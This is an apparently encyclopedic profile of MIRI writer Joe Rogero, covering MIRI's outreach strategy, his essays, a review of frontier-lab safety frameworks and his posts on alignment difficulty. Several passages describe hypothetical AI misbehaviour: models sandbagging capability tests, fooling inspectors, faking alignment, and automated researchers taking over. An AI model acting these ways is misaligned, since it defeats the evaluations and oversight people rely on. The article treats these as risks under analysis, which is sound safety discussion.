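# Joe Rogero's work on MIRI's communications team and his public writing

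## MIRI's turn to public outreach and Rogero's hiring, 2023 to 2024

Joe Rogero is a writer and editor on the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. He joined in 2024 after a career in reliability engineering. He also posts under his own name on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a public discussion site for the rationalist community, which cares about clear reasoning, and the EA Forum is one for the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

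His main subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. MIRI argues that a superintelligence built with existing methods would probably kill everyone. It thinks this because nobody is close to solving alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want or what is good for them, for a system smarter than its makers. MIRI says that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, but it wants an international halt, an agreement among governments to stop development toward superintelligence until people know how to proceed safely.

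### Why MIRI changed course

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It spent much of the next two decades on technical research and building a community around the problem. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that its latest research push had largely failed. The staff spent 2021 and 2022 looking for another plan.

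By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had proved more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which suggested that less time was left for research. The good news was that people outside the field were listening. Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, was the magazine's most-viewed page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

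MIRI (2024) announced its new direction on 4 January, in a strategy update by Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive. He dated the change itself to 2023 and gave three objectives:

- **Policy:** make it likelier that the major governments reach an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.
- **Communications:** explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, partly so that other people find it easier to discuss.
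- **Research:** keep funding a portfolio that includes alignment, along with work that supports the other two objectives.

Research would probably come last. Bourgon thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. The case for the change therefore depends heavily on pessimism about alignment research, and anyone who thinks that research is going tolerably well has much less reason to accept it. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. According to a dissenting note in the update, research remained the organisation's comparative advantage, and technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

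### From two people to five

At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Rob Bensinger, who had done most of its work alone since 2014, and Gretta Duleba, who had joined full time in September 2023 to build a department. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* lists three hires from that winter and spring. Harlan Stewart, a former mathematics and programming instructor, joined as a generalist in February, and Rogero and Howe joined as writers in late April. In the April newsletter, Stewart described a second hiring round as nearly over, which is consistent with the late April hires.

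One remark seems to suggest a later date. In the discussion after MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy on 29 May, Duleba wrote that Rogero and Howe were full time only as of that week. Both probably joined in late April and worked less than full time for their first month or so. Howe had been teaching high school English, so the end of the school year would explain his delay in going full time, though nobody involved gives a reason. Rogero wrote on 6 June that he had started at MIRI a few weeks earlier.

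Duleba wanted people who wrote very well, kept to valid arguments and already shared MIRI's outlook. Candidates with all three qualities were much harder to find than candidates with one or two. He did not ask for a background in machine learning, which Rogero lacked. Rogero had worked as a reliability engineer, a job that involves investigating industrial equipment failures, estimating what is likely to go wrong next, and persuading managers to pay for prevention. On his EA Forum profile, he says the work often required him to spell out how a proposed expense would improve the bottom line. He says it also made him good at asking how many people something might affect and how likely an outcome is. He also offers his services as an editor, and reports cutting a third of a corporate document while keeping everything its owner needed.

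Rogero later said that he did this for about eight years in oil and gas, and that his main regret about leaving was not doing it sooner. He had thought his strengths didn't suit any opening in AI safety, but eventually concluded that he had underestimated them. He started by volunteering, giving early feedback on websites about AI risk and leading study groups through AI Safety Quest, which helps newcomers enter the field. He still gives introductory calls for AI Safety Quest, and he ran its mentorship programme, MAGIS. Leading the study groups helped when he applied to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. He became a teaching fellow on its AI Safety Fundamentals course, the post he held before joining MIRI. His MIRI staff page also lists consulting work for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA).

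### How the team meant to speak

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba set out the plan that the new writers were to carry out. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Because policymakers usually compromise, she expected them to weaken any AI law until it was useless. She thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they came to believe that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI would ask for an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if governments later chose to.

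Policymakers and their staff were therefore the main audience. The secondary audiences were their advisers, especially those with a national security background, and the voting public. Duleba also wanted to keep talking to technical readers, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

Several people had told her to be more diplomatic, but she declined. She argued that plenty of organisations already took the diplomatic route, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something milder in public, so no one else was being candid. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was handling them, and she doubted that a softened message could motivate measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wanted.

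She sorted the work into "rock" content, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, which responds to the news. The rock content came first and consisted of a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to skip. The team would not organise protests, build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities or try to make Yudkowsky more famous.

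In late 2024, Howe described the rules for MIRI's writers in *Communications in Hard Mode*. They should avoid euphemism, say only what they believe, and not use arguments they know to be weak, even when those arguments would work. If they ask for a halt that might last decades, it should be because they think nothing less is enough, not because they hope to settle for milder regulations. Howe also ruled out hidden intentions, playing for applause and party politics. He found these rules hard to reconcile with being readable, because people used to marketing may take lively prose for a sales pitch and become suspicious.

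### The objection to bluntness

Plenty of readers liked the candour, but others thought it would backfire. The sharpest objection came in the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. One critic saw a substantial chance that AI takeover would kill at least a billion people, but put the chance that it would kill everyone below half. The critic argued that an AI that cared about humans even slightly, or had to bargain with something that did, might spend a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping some alive. If MIRI says "everyone" and will not defend the word against its best critics, the critic added, reasonable allies will have to distance themselves from MIRI.

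The critic suggested saying that AI might violently take over the world. Duleba answered that this sounded like a *Terminator* film, in which plucky humans band together and win, and that discussing stranger outcomes was a poor use of "weirdness points". Another reader fairly objected that her own strategy had just rejected advice to hoard such points. On the substance, though, her defenders reasonably argued that few people would feel much relief at learning that AI might keep a handful of humans, or some brain scans.

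A reader who replied to Howe's essay was more worried about tone. The reader argued that near-certainty of doom sounds crazy to most people, so opponents will attack that claim and discredit the rest along with it. The reader thought it would be safer to say that experts disagree, that alignment may be very hard, and that nobody should build such a system without a strong case that it is safe. Someone else objected that it would be dishonest for people who are sure to say "we're not sure."

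Howe argues that MIRI can sacrifice respectability but must keep its credibility. He wants the team to sound only as alarmed as the situation warrants, and he expects readers who see that MIRI means what it says to come to trust it. This is a good answer to the charge that MIRI exaggerates for effect, but a weaker one to the charge that it is overconfident. Howe asks his colleagues to express their uncertainty, but a writer can follow all his rules and still be sincerely wrong about how uncertain to be. In 2024 nobody had much evidence about which approach persuades more people, and in his recap Howe treats the team's ideas about messaging as hypotheses that still needed testing.

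### What came out in 2024

The communications team published little in this period, and Howe admits that some of its members were disappointed. The website missed its planned launch dates in 2024 and opened quietly some time later, with a plain-language explanation of the AI problem and a short briefing. The main difficulty was writing the text. MIRI was used to writing for technical readers, and its senior staff and new writers disagreed about what would work for anyone else and doubted each other's approaches. The senior staff knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching hard ideas to ordinary audiences.

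Most of the visible output came from other people. Stewart revived the newsletter in April after almost two years. Yudkowsky appeared on *PBS News Hour* in August and debated the physicist Stephen Wolfram on a podcast in November. Staff went to at least six conferences, and in the second half of the year the writers helped MIRI's new Technical Governance Team finish its papers. Duleba had admitted in the spring that the team was weak on current events, partly because the recent hires preferred work that would last. At the end of the year she stepped back to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties.

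Howe writes that Rogero was MIRI's liaison with some of the smaller organisations and with individuals who wanted to help, and that he tried out systems for quickly testing messages on an audience. Howe adds that Rogero may seem underrepresented in the account because MIRI was not yet ready to talk about the projects he had been working on.

When Alex Vermeer appealed to supporters in *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, a reader on the EA Forum complained that the update gave barely any detail about what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of the communications team conceded that it lacked detail and said the year's energy had gone into hiring, new teams, a bigger office and content that MIRI would announce later.

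### Rogero's own posts

LessWrong lists eight posts by Rogero from 2024. Two concern the MAGIS mentorship programme, and two announce a community gathering in New York. The other four are essays and summaries he wrote on his own behalf.

The first pair, *Situational Awareness Summarized*, appeared on 6 and 7 June. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just published *Situational Awareness*, a report of about 160 pages on how soon AI would match and then pass human researchers. Rogero wanted a version for people who would never read the full report. He pointed readers to Bensinger's response for the typical MIRI view and saved his own opinions for the end of each post.

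Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", using orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Computing power for training grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected another 2 to 3 by 2027. Better algorithms had added 1 to 2 more, and he expected a further 1 to 3. A third factor, "unhobbling", covers techniques that bring out abilities a model already has, such as prompting it to reason step by step. He estimated its contribution at about 2 orders of magnitude, with wide error bars. If the trend continued, he argued, AI could soon do the work of AI researchers. Perhaps 100 million automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year, and superintelligence would soon follow.

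Rogero largely accepted the direction of Aschenbrenner's argument but questioned some of its steps. Aschenbrenner had cited industry insiders' optimism as evidence that a shortage of training data would not stop progress. Rogero considered this very weak evidence, since a chief executive who told investors that progress had hit a wall would not keep the job. He also suspected double counting, because some of the gains attributed to better algorithms might have come from unhobbling. And he wondered why the speed-up should stop at ten times if the first month's improvements made the second month faster.

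His biggest complaint came in the second part. Aschenbrenner had given a single paragraph to the possibility that the automated researchers might take over, and Rogero asked why 100 million of them would listen to humans. A reader replied that systems trained like current chatbots would presumably do what their training had taught them. Rogero answered that nobody knows exactly what training teaches them. Training rewards answers that human evaluators call good, which is different from rewarding answers that are good for people.

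The two November essays are moral philosophy. *Flipping Out*, posted on 12 November, defends taking a bet that critics of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, often held against him. A powerful being offers to flip a coin. Heads slightly more than doubles the expected value of the world, and tails destroys the universe. Rogero called himself too lazy to write out the mathematics. If the world is now worth V, the flip gives a half chance of a little over 2V and a half chance of nothing, so its expected value is a little over V. Someone who always maximises expected value would therefore accept the bet every time it is offered, even though the chance of surviving ten flips is 1 in 1,024.

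Most people conclude that maximising expected value must be a mistake, but Rogero thinks they have not imagined how good the prize would be. Doubling the value of the world means adding as much value as everything in it and everything its future might hold, so twice as many people, or people twice as happy, would not come close. He suggests the prize would be more like a world where everyone stops ageing, becomes much wiser and is almost immune to suffering. He adds that humanity already risks extinction, from superintelligence among other things, and that any change large enough to double the world's value would change that risk too. He also thinks the flipping would eventually stop, because the universe would be so good that the being had nothing left to offer.

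That last step helps less than it seems to. Even if the universe could become at most a thousand times better, the being could still double the universe's value nine times, and the chance of surviving nine flips is 1 in 512.

In the main reply on the EA Forum, a commenter questioned whether one should maximise expected value at all. The commenter cited a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that describes a similar gamble, with a 99.9% chance of winning each round and only the player's own life at stake. Beckstead and Thomas show that both accepting and refusing such gambles lead to implausible conclusions. Maximising expected value tends to concentrate all the value in a tiny probability, and the commenter was not confident enough in the rule to stake the universe on it. Rogero answered that people rarely know enough to do the calculation properly, but that expected value is still useful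 as an ideal that helps them notice when a decision looks like a poor trade. The commenter replied that the essay had made a stronger claim, that one ought to take the bet. The commenter was more convincing. Rogero shows that the prize is bigger than people think, but this gives someone who doubts the rule no reason to follow it.

*Cost, Not Sacrifice*, posted eight days later, scored 75 points, the most of any post he put on LessWrong through October 2025. It starts from a puzzle on the *Bayesian Conspiracy* podcast, in which a trustworthy stranger offers $10,000 for one finger and multiplies the offer by ten for each additional finger, up to $10 trillion for all ten. Eneasz Brodski, one of the hosts, preferred to keep his fingers, but he felt terrible after friends pointed out how much good the money could do.

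Rogero advises against sorting choices into selfish and selfless. If someone values what $10 trillion can do for the world more than their ten fingers, he thinks they should sell, since they are giving up the fingers for something they want more. If they value the fingers more, they should keep them, and if they feel guilty about that, they should ask whether they are failing to meet their own standard or somebody else's. Rogero himself would sell all ten. He credits Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* with freeing him from duties he had never chosen, after which he discovered that he wanted to help people anyway. When he was an engineer, he gave part of his salary to the Against Malaria Foundation and kept the rest because he did not want to live as a pauper.

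The main objection was that fingers are not fungible, since no sum can buy them back if the seller regrets the deal, and that in one sense their value to their owner is therefore infinite. Rogero replied that the same is true of a human life and of reading a spoiler, and that people still have to weigh such things against each other. He agreed that the choice can hurt but denied that it calls for guilt. The objector accepted that people must weigh these things but thought this explained why they hesitate over such decisions and regret them.

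Another reader made a simpler point that is harder to answer. They would feel guilty about keeping the fingers because helping others was one of their own values, not one imposed on them. Rogero's test is whether the standard behind the guilt is one's own, so it allows for this kind of guilt, but it doesn't cover what to do about it.

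## February to June 2025: AI companies' safety plans and whether to work for them

Rogero published three longer pieces in the first half of 2025. The first, *What We Can Do to Prevent Extinction by AI*, appeared on 24 February and lists actions an ordinary person can take. He called it a draft and said it reflected only his personal views, though some of the ideas came from a brainstorming session at MIRI.

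His main advice is to tell other people, plainly, that AI might kill everyone. As an example of what happens when nobody does, he cites a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman didn't correct him and went on to talk about the better jobs of the future.

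Rogero doubted that someone starting in alignment research now would produce anything in time, so he suggested that technically minded people work on the problems governments would need solved to regulate AI. He also mentioned a long email exchange with a machine learning engineer about whether to work for Anthropic, and said it might one day become an article. His June essay on that question is probably that article.

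### Five safety frameworks

By early 2025 the main frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) reviewed five of these frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The piece came out on 10 April in the MIRI Single Author Series, which carries a disclaimer that each piece gives the beliefs of its named authors and does not necessarily represent the views of MIRI as a whole.

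| Framework | What the reviewers liked | One of their complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025) | Anthropic admits that tests may not show everything a model can do | It leaves out highly persuasive AI because nobody understands that risk well enough |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | OpenAI promises to look for unknown kinds of risk | It lets itself keep developing models that it rates "high" risk even after safeguards |
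| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | DeepMind discusses AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals | It builds its thresholds around the routes to harm that its staff can foresee |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Meta names conditions under which it would stop | It ignores any catastrophe whose causes its staff cannot trace and simulate |
| xAI, draft Risk Management Framework (February 2025) | xAI admits that its plans for loss of control are unfinished | It has no answer for benchmarks that look reliable and aren't |

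The reviewers compare a lab to someone walking through a minefield, who must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the mines they can't yet detect. Most of the frameworks try to do the first of these. Anthropic and DeepMind also do some of the second, since they publish research on catching misbehaviour in models. The reviewers found almost nothing on the third.

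They therefore want each lab to give numerical estimates of the total risk it is creating, how much its safeguards reduce that risk, and how often its tests miss a danger. They also want it to state the highest residual risk (the risk left after all available safeguards) at which it would still carry on. Rough guesses would do, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by some route the lab hasn't thought of. They argue that even a guess that is only good to a factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

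They ask for the total because individually small risks can add up. Anthropic had promised a compelling case that no single threat it left out was substantial. But if it left out fifty independent threats with a 0.1% chance each, the chance that at least one would happen is about 4.9%. Persuasion was also a bad omission, because not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small.

### Why passing a test proves little

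Labs usually decide which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do, but a test result is only a lower bound on the model's abilities. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, but the testers may also have prompted it badly, or it may have underperformed on purpose. Someone may later get more out of the same model with further training or better tools, as happened with step-by-step prompting. A lab that treats the test result as an upper bound will therefore sometimes apply too few safeguards.

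The timing of the tests leaves another gap. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, but nobody knows whether a 1.5-fold increase could produce a dangerous ability between tests.

Collman and colleagues insert the missing words in braces to show how the labs' wording hides this problem. For example, they describe DeepMind's safeguards as applying to models "{assessed as} reaching a CCL", or critical capability level, DeepMind's term for a danger threshold. The original wording implies that every model that reaches the threshold gets the safeguards, but the added words show that only models DeepMind *believes* have reached it do, so a dangerous model that the tests miss gets no extra safeguards.

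This criticism is a little unfair as a point about wording, since any company can act only on what it believes, but it helps identify a case DeepMind left out. DeepMind said what it would do when a test raised an alarm, but made no allowance for a test that failed to raise one when it should have. Rogero used to be a reliability engineer, and engineers in that field call these "evident" and "hidden" failures and plan for them separately.

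### What oil companies and nuclear plants do

The petroleum industry often separates "known" risks from "unknown" ones. A risk counts as known once someone has documented it and management has either approved a plan to reduce it or explicitly accepted it. After an accident or near miss, investigators try to move risks from unknown to known. Nuclear operators must understand their plants deeply and build in enough backups that they can often recover from several unprecedented failures at once. NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

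Other industries already assume that they have missed something and make a named person responsible for accepting the remaining risk, so the reviewers aren't inventing a special standard for AI. The comparison supports the demand for numbers less well, because oil companies can learn from a long record of accidents and near misses, and nobody has such a record for superintelligences. The reviewers admit that good risk management usually takes an industry decades of trial and error. They also point out that an AI, unlike a pressure vessel, might try to fool its inspectors.

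So a lab's number would be partly invented, and a lab that needs investors would be tempted to invent a low one. The reviewers reply that outsiders could criticize the number once it was published. That is a good reply as long as somebody can act on the criticism. The reviewers suggest auditors and regulators with the power to halt dangerous research. Without those, publishing a number may not change much.

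They also argue that an honest estimate would show continued development to be reckless, and they think labs don't publish one for that reason. They offer little evidence about the labs' motives and admit they can only guess at the mix of honest mistakes and cynicism, but the rest of the review doesn't depend on the claim about motive.

### Anthropic's framework in 2026

Anthropic has since done part of what they asked but has dropped a promise they would have wanted it to keep. In February 2026, it abandoned its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It now recommends safety measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

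In return, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the risk remaining after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is close to what the 2025 review called for, except that Anthropic does not have to quantify the risk or name a level at which it would stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research group GovAI welcomed the extra transparency and preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But it noted that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

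The reports also show why the reviewers wanted numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. A reader can't tell from those words whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Individual employees have been more specific. In September, CBS News reported that a top Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, though that estimate was for AI in general, not the company's own models.

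Later evidence supports the worry about hidden failures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone can find this worrying without expecting extinction, because the whole system depends on noticing when a model crosses a threshold.

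Anthropic's framework therefore does a better job of explaining how the company reaches its conclusions than the one Collman and colleagues criticised. It also now deals openly with the chance that models have abilities the tests missed, but it still doesn't meet the critics' central demand.

### Should anyone work at a frontier lab?

On 11 June Rogero published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*. Several software engineers had asked him whether they should, and his answer is always no. He argues that a frontier lab mainly produces capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and that this brings extinction closer as long as nobody has solved alignment. He thinks joining to work on safety doesn't avoid this problem, because most safety work at the labs either helps the next product or gives the company an excuse to continue. His best example is reinforcement learning from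 human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots marketable.

He then goes through five reasons people give for joining anyway.

The first is that labs are the best place to make progress on alignment, since they have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the best researchers. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark research. But he thinks labs put far more effort into capabilities, will use any safety result that helps with capabilities, and may forbid employees from taking important insights elsewhere.

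A reader asked how the leading labs would align their systems if they employed no alignment researchers, arguing that even good outside research is wasted unless someone inside can apply it. Rogero replied that if outsiders wrote a "Manual of Flawless Alignment", the labs' ordinary engineers could probably use it. That is true of a flawless manual, but real research arrives in pieces that someone has to adapt to a particular model, and Rogero didn't address this in the reply.

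Rogero is less critical of alignment research itself than the essay may suggest. In a 2026 comment on the EA Forum, he wrote that he supports many kinds of it, and that he expects most to fail but thinks they are still worth trying. He thought research into how models work internally was probably worth doing even if it also helped companies train smarter models. He did not support work such as automating AI research.

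The second reason is that insiders can blow the whistle. Rogero has some sympathy for this, but he expects labs to keep their most important secrets among senior staff, so a new hire may never learn them. A whistleblower also probably gets only one chance, and may wait too long to use it, because there may never be a single piece of evidence that outsiders would recognise as decisive.

In early 2025, before this essay was finished, Rogero wrote on the EA Forum that another post had moved him somewhat in favour of having "at least a few" competent, safety-minded people at major labs. He mainly imagined one well-placed person warning the public about an obvious and immediate threat, and he still doubted that one more researcher should go to Anthropic. This is compatible with "always no" only if that is advice for the people who ask him and not a rule for everyone, because someone has to work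 at a lab to give such a warning.

Anthropic now promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, to protect staff who report violations of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. These promises weaken Rogero's point about access but don't address the lack of a decisive piece of evidence.

Rogero finds the third reason, that employees can steer the company, the hardest to take seriously. Employees would have to gain influence, resist absorbing the company's outlook, push against its financial interests and then survive the backlash. He notes that many safety-focused people had tried at OpenAI and left. A critic called this selective fatalism, since companies consist of people whose beliefs affect what the company does.

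Part of the disagreement is about what someone working at a lab can influence. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. A person in that job might improve how a model behaves without slowing anything down, and Rogero's argument is mostly about slowing down. He says the main test of a lab is whether it can notice that its efforts are failing and stop. In 2025 he thought every major lab failed that test, and he returned to the theme that October in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct*. He told one commenter that Anthropic couldn't follow advice to delay for long, because investors would leave.

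Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the six-week delay in January. The pause is a partial counterexample to Rogero's essay, since it shows more restraint than the essay would lead one to expect. However, six weeks is short, and Rogero had in mind stopping development, which is different from delaying a release.

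The fourth reason is to gain experience. Rogero accepted this reason until a coworker pointed out how hard it is to get hired. Anyone good enough for a research job at a frontier lab can probably do good research somewhere else, and he thinks the labs' high turnover and scarce mentoring make them poor places to learn. This may be right about basic skill, but people can learn some things about training the largest models only at the companies that train them.

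The last reason is "better me than the alternative," meaning that someone will take the job, so it might as well be someone who cares about safety. Rogero replies that this makes sense only if the new hire won't speed up capabilities, will improve safety, and has nothing better to do outside the AI companies. He says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not doing his job too well. He also thinks it is plainly a mistake to assume that policy is hopeless, because many policymakers are privately worried and most Americans support regulation.

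His alternatives include policy groups and independent research organisations, including METR. METR's work on Anthropic shows both the promise and the limits of staying outside AI companies. It could publicly disagree with Anthropic about a threshold, but only because Anthropic had given it private data. An earlier review of the same Risk Report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it asked for no redactions.

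### The case-by-case view

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, had considered the same question in 2023 and updated its answer in 2024. It concluded that "it's complicated". It thinks some safety, security and governance jobs at frontier labs are among the most useful anywhere, even if the company as a whole makes things more dangerous. It also rates the experience highly, but warns that the pay makes it hard to leave and that colleagues may gradually change a person's mind.

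80,000 Hours' position is closer to Rogero's than this suggests. It recommends against most jobs at these companies, including sales, marketing and research aimed at more powerful models. It also rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, because a company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best. The two mainly disagree about a small number of safety jobs, and 80,000 Hours' approach to these seems more sensible, since the answer should depend on the work. But its advice also has a drawback, which a reader raised in the discussion of an earlier essay, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, by asking whether recommending these jobs lends the labs some of 80,000 Hours' good reputation.

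### The commenters' numbers

The critic who complained of fatalism thought Rogero's case failed if the labs had even a 20% chance of creating an aligned superintelligence, because one new employee who raised that to 20.01% would have done an enormous amount of good. A defender of Rogero replied with a hypothetical in which nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving alignment. If the new employee also sped up the lab, and so lowered the nonprofits' chances by 0.0025 percentage points, the good and the harm would cancel out.

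That figure is correct if the two efforts are independent and either success is enough. The labs have an 80% chance of failing and the nonprofits 20%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 84%. Adding 0.01 to the labs' chance of success helps only if the nonprofits fail, so it raises the overall chance by 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Taking 0.0025 from the nonprofits' chance hurts only if the labs fail, so it lowers the overall chance by 0.0025 × 0.8, which is also 0.002.

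If the nonprofits' 80 points built up evenly over 20 years, the 0.0025-point margin would take about five and a half hours to accumulate. On those assumptions, a lab employee who made superintelligence arrive a day sooner would do more harm than good.

But the efforts probably aren't independent, since both groups are more likely to succeed if alignment turns out to be easy and more likely to fail if it is very hard. Suppose the nonprofits would fail in only 5% of the cases that the extra lab work rescues, while the lab would fail in 95% of the cases that the nonprofits lose. The break-even loss is then about 0.0005 points, which makes joining look even worse.

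The labs might instead be more likely to succeed in cases where the nonprofits fail, which would make lab work worth more. The critic expected successful alignment to look like normal deep learning, which labs already do, and expected theoretical approaches to fail. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) offers some support for this, arguing that alignment is itself an AI capability and doubting methods that show no signs of working on current models. Replacing both 5% and 95% with 60% raises the break-even loss to 0.01 points, four times the original figure.

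The assumption that success by either labs or nonprofits is enough is weaker. A nonprofit's solution does no good if the company building superintelligence ignores it. If labs would adopt it only half the time, the overall chance of success falls to 52%, and the break-even loss rises to 0.015 points, six times the original. Rogero himself raised a further problem, that some lab would cut corners even with a perfect manual. That lowers the value of everyone's success, but if it lowers it equally for labs and nonprofits, the break-even point doesn't change.

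The defender's 80% also assumed "enough time", which the nonprofits won't get if the labs keep racing. If their chance is 10% instead, the break-even loss is about 0.011 points, so a lab employee could do over four times as much damage to their chances before cancelling out the same gain. Rogero's advice is therefore most convincing to someone who, like him, thinks an international halt is achievable, and who doubts that the labs' methods can work. The critic had complained about roughly this, saying that Rogero presented the essay as common sense for anyone worried about extinction when it depended on controversial beliefs about who could solve alignment.

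## October 2025: eight short posts on why alignment is hard

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers that MIRI had been planning since 2024. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book predicts that the first superintelligence would probably be misaligned, because its makers wouldn't be competent enough to align it, and that it would then wipe out humanity. MIRI already held this view before the book came out.

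Rogero set out to answer a few of the book's reviews but found that many of his answers needed groundwork, so he published eight short posts on LessWrong between 3 and 10 October. In his introduction to them, *Against Muddling Through*, he says he is mainly worried about plans that rely on AIs to do most of the alignment work. He writes about his own concerns and acknowledges that other people made many of the arguments first. He doesn't present the posts as part of the book or its online resources.

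Rogero split the case into small claims so that readers could say which one they rejected. He ended each post with a list of likely cruxes, the points a disagreement depends on. The first seven claims lead up to the eighth, a prediction that nobody will get "docile, brilliant AIs" before solving alignment.

By December 2025, the eight posts had 46 comments on LessWrong, 41 of them on *LLMs are badly misaligned* and *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. The first five posts scored between 21 and 28 points each and the last three between 2 and 7, so fewer people seem to have followed the series to its end.

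### Why good is harder than smart

*Good is a smaller target than smart* starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The thesis leaves open which goals are likely, so Rogero turns to algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A long string of alternating As and Bs has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random jumble of letters has high complexity because the program has to spell it out.

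Rogero thinks the basic procedure for competence is simple. An agent searches through the actions it could take, estimates how much of some quantity X each would produce, and takes the one that would produce the most. Doing this well in the real world may require an enormous machine. Human values, by contrast, are a mess of overlapping and conflicting drives, and he would be shocked if his own fit into a handful of pages. He concludes that giving an AI those particular values takes more work than making it competent.

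That doesn't quite follow. A language model has already learned a lot about what people value, so its makers may only need to point its motives at that knowledge, which could take a much shorter description than the values themselves. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues one chosen concept out of all those it has. If that is right, the difficulty is in directing the AI's motives, and the complexity of human values matters less than Rogero's first post suggests. He says himself that the post isn't a crux for him.

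The second post, *Goodness is harder to achieve than competence*, is about pointing an AI at the right goals. It answers the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had objected in his review of the book that counting possible goals proves little. He wrote that most directions in which someone can fire a gun miss the target, but that this isn't evidence about how likely someone who is aiming is to miss. Rogero replied that he can confidently predict a miss if the target is somewhere beyond the Moon and MacAskill is firing a musket.

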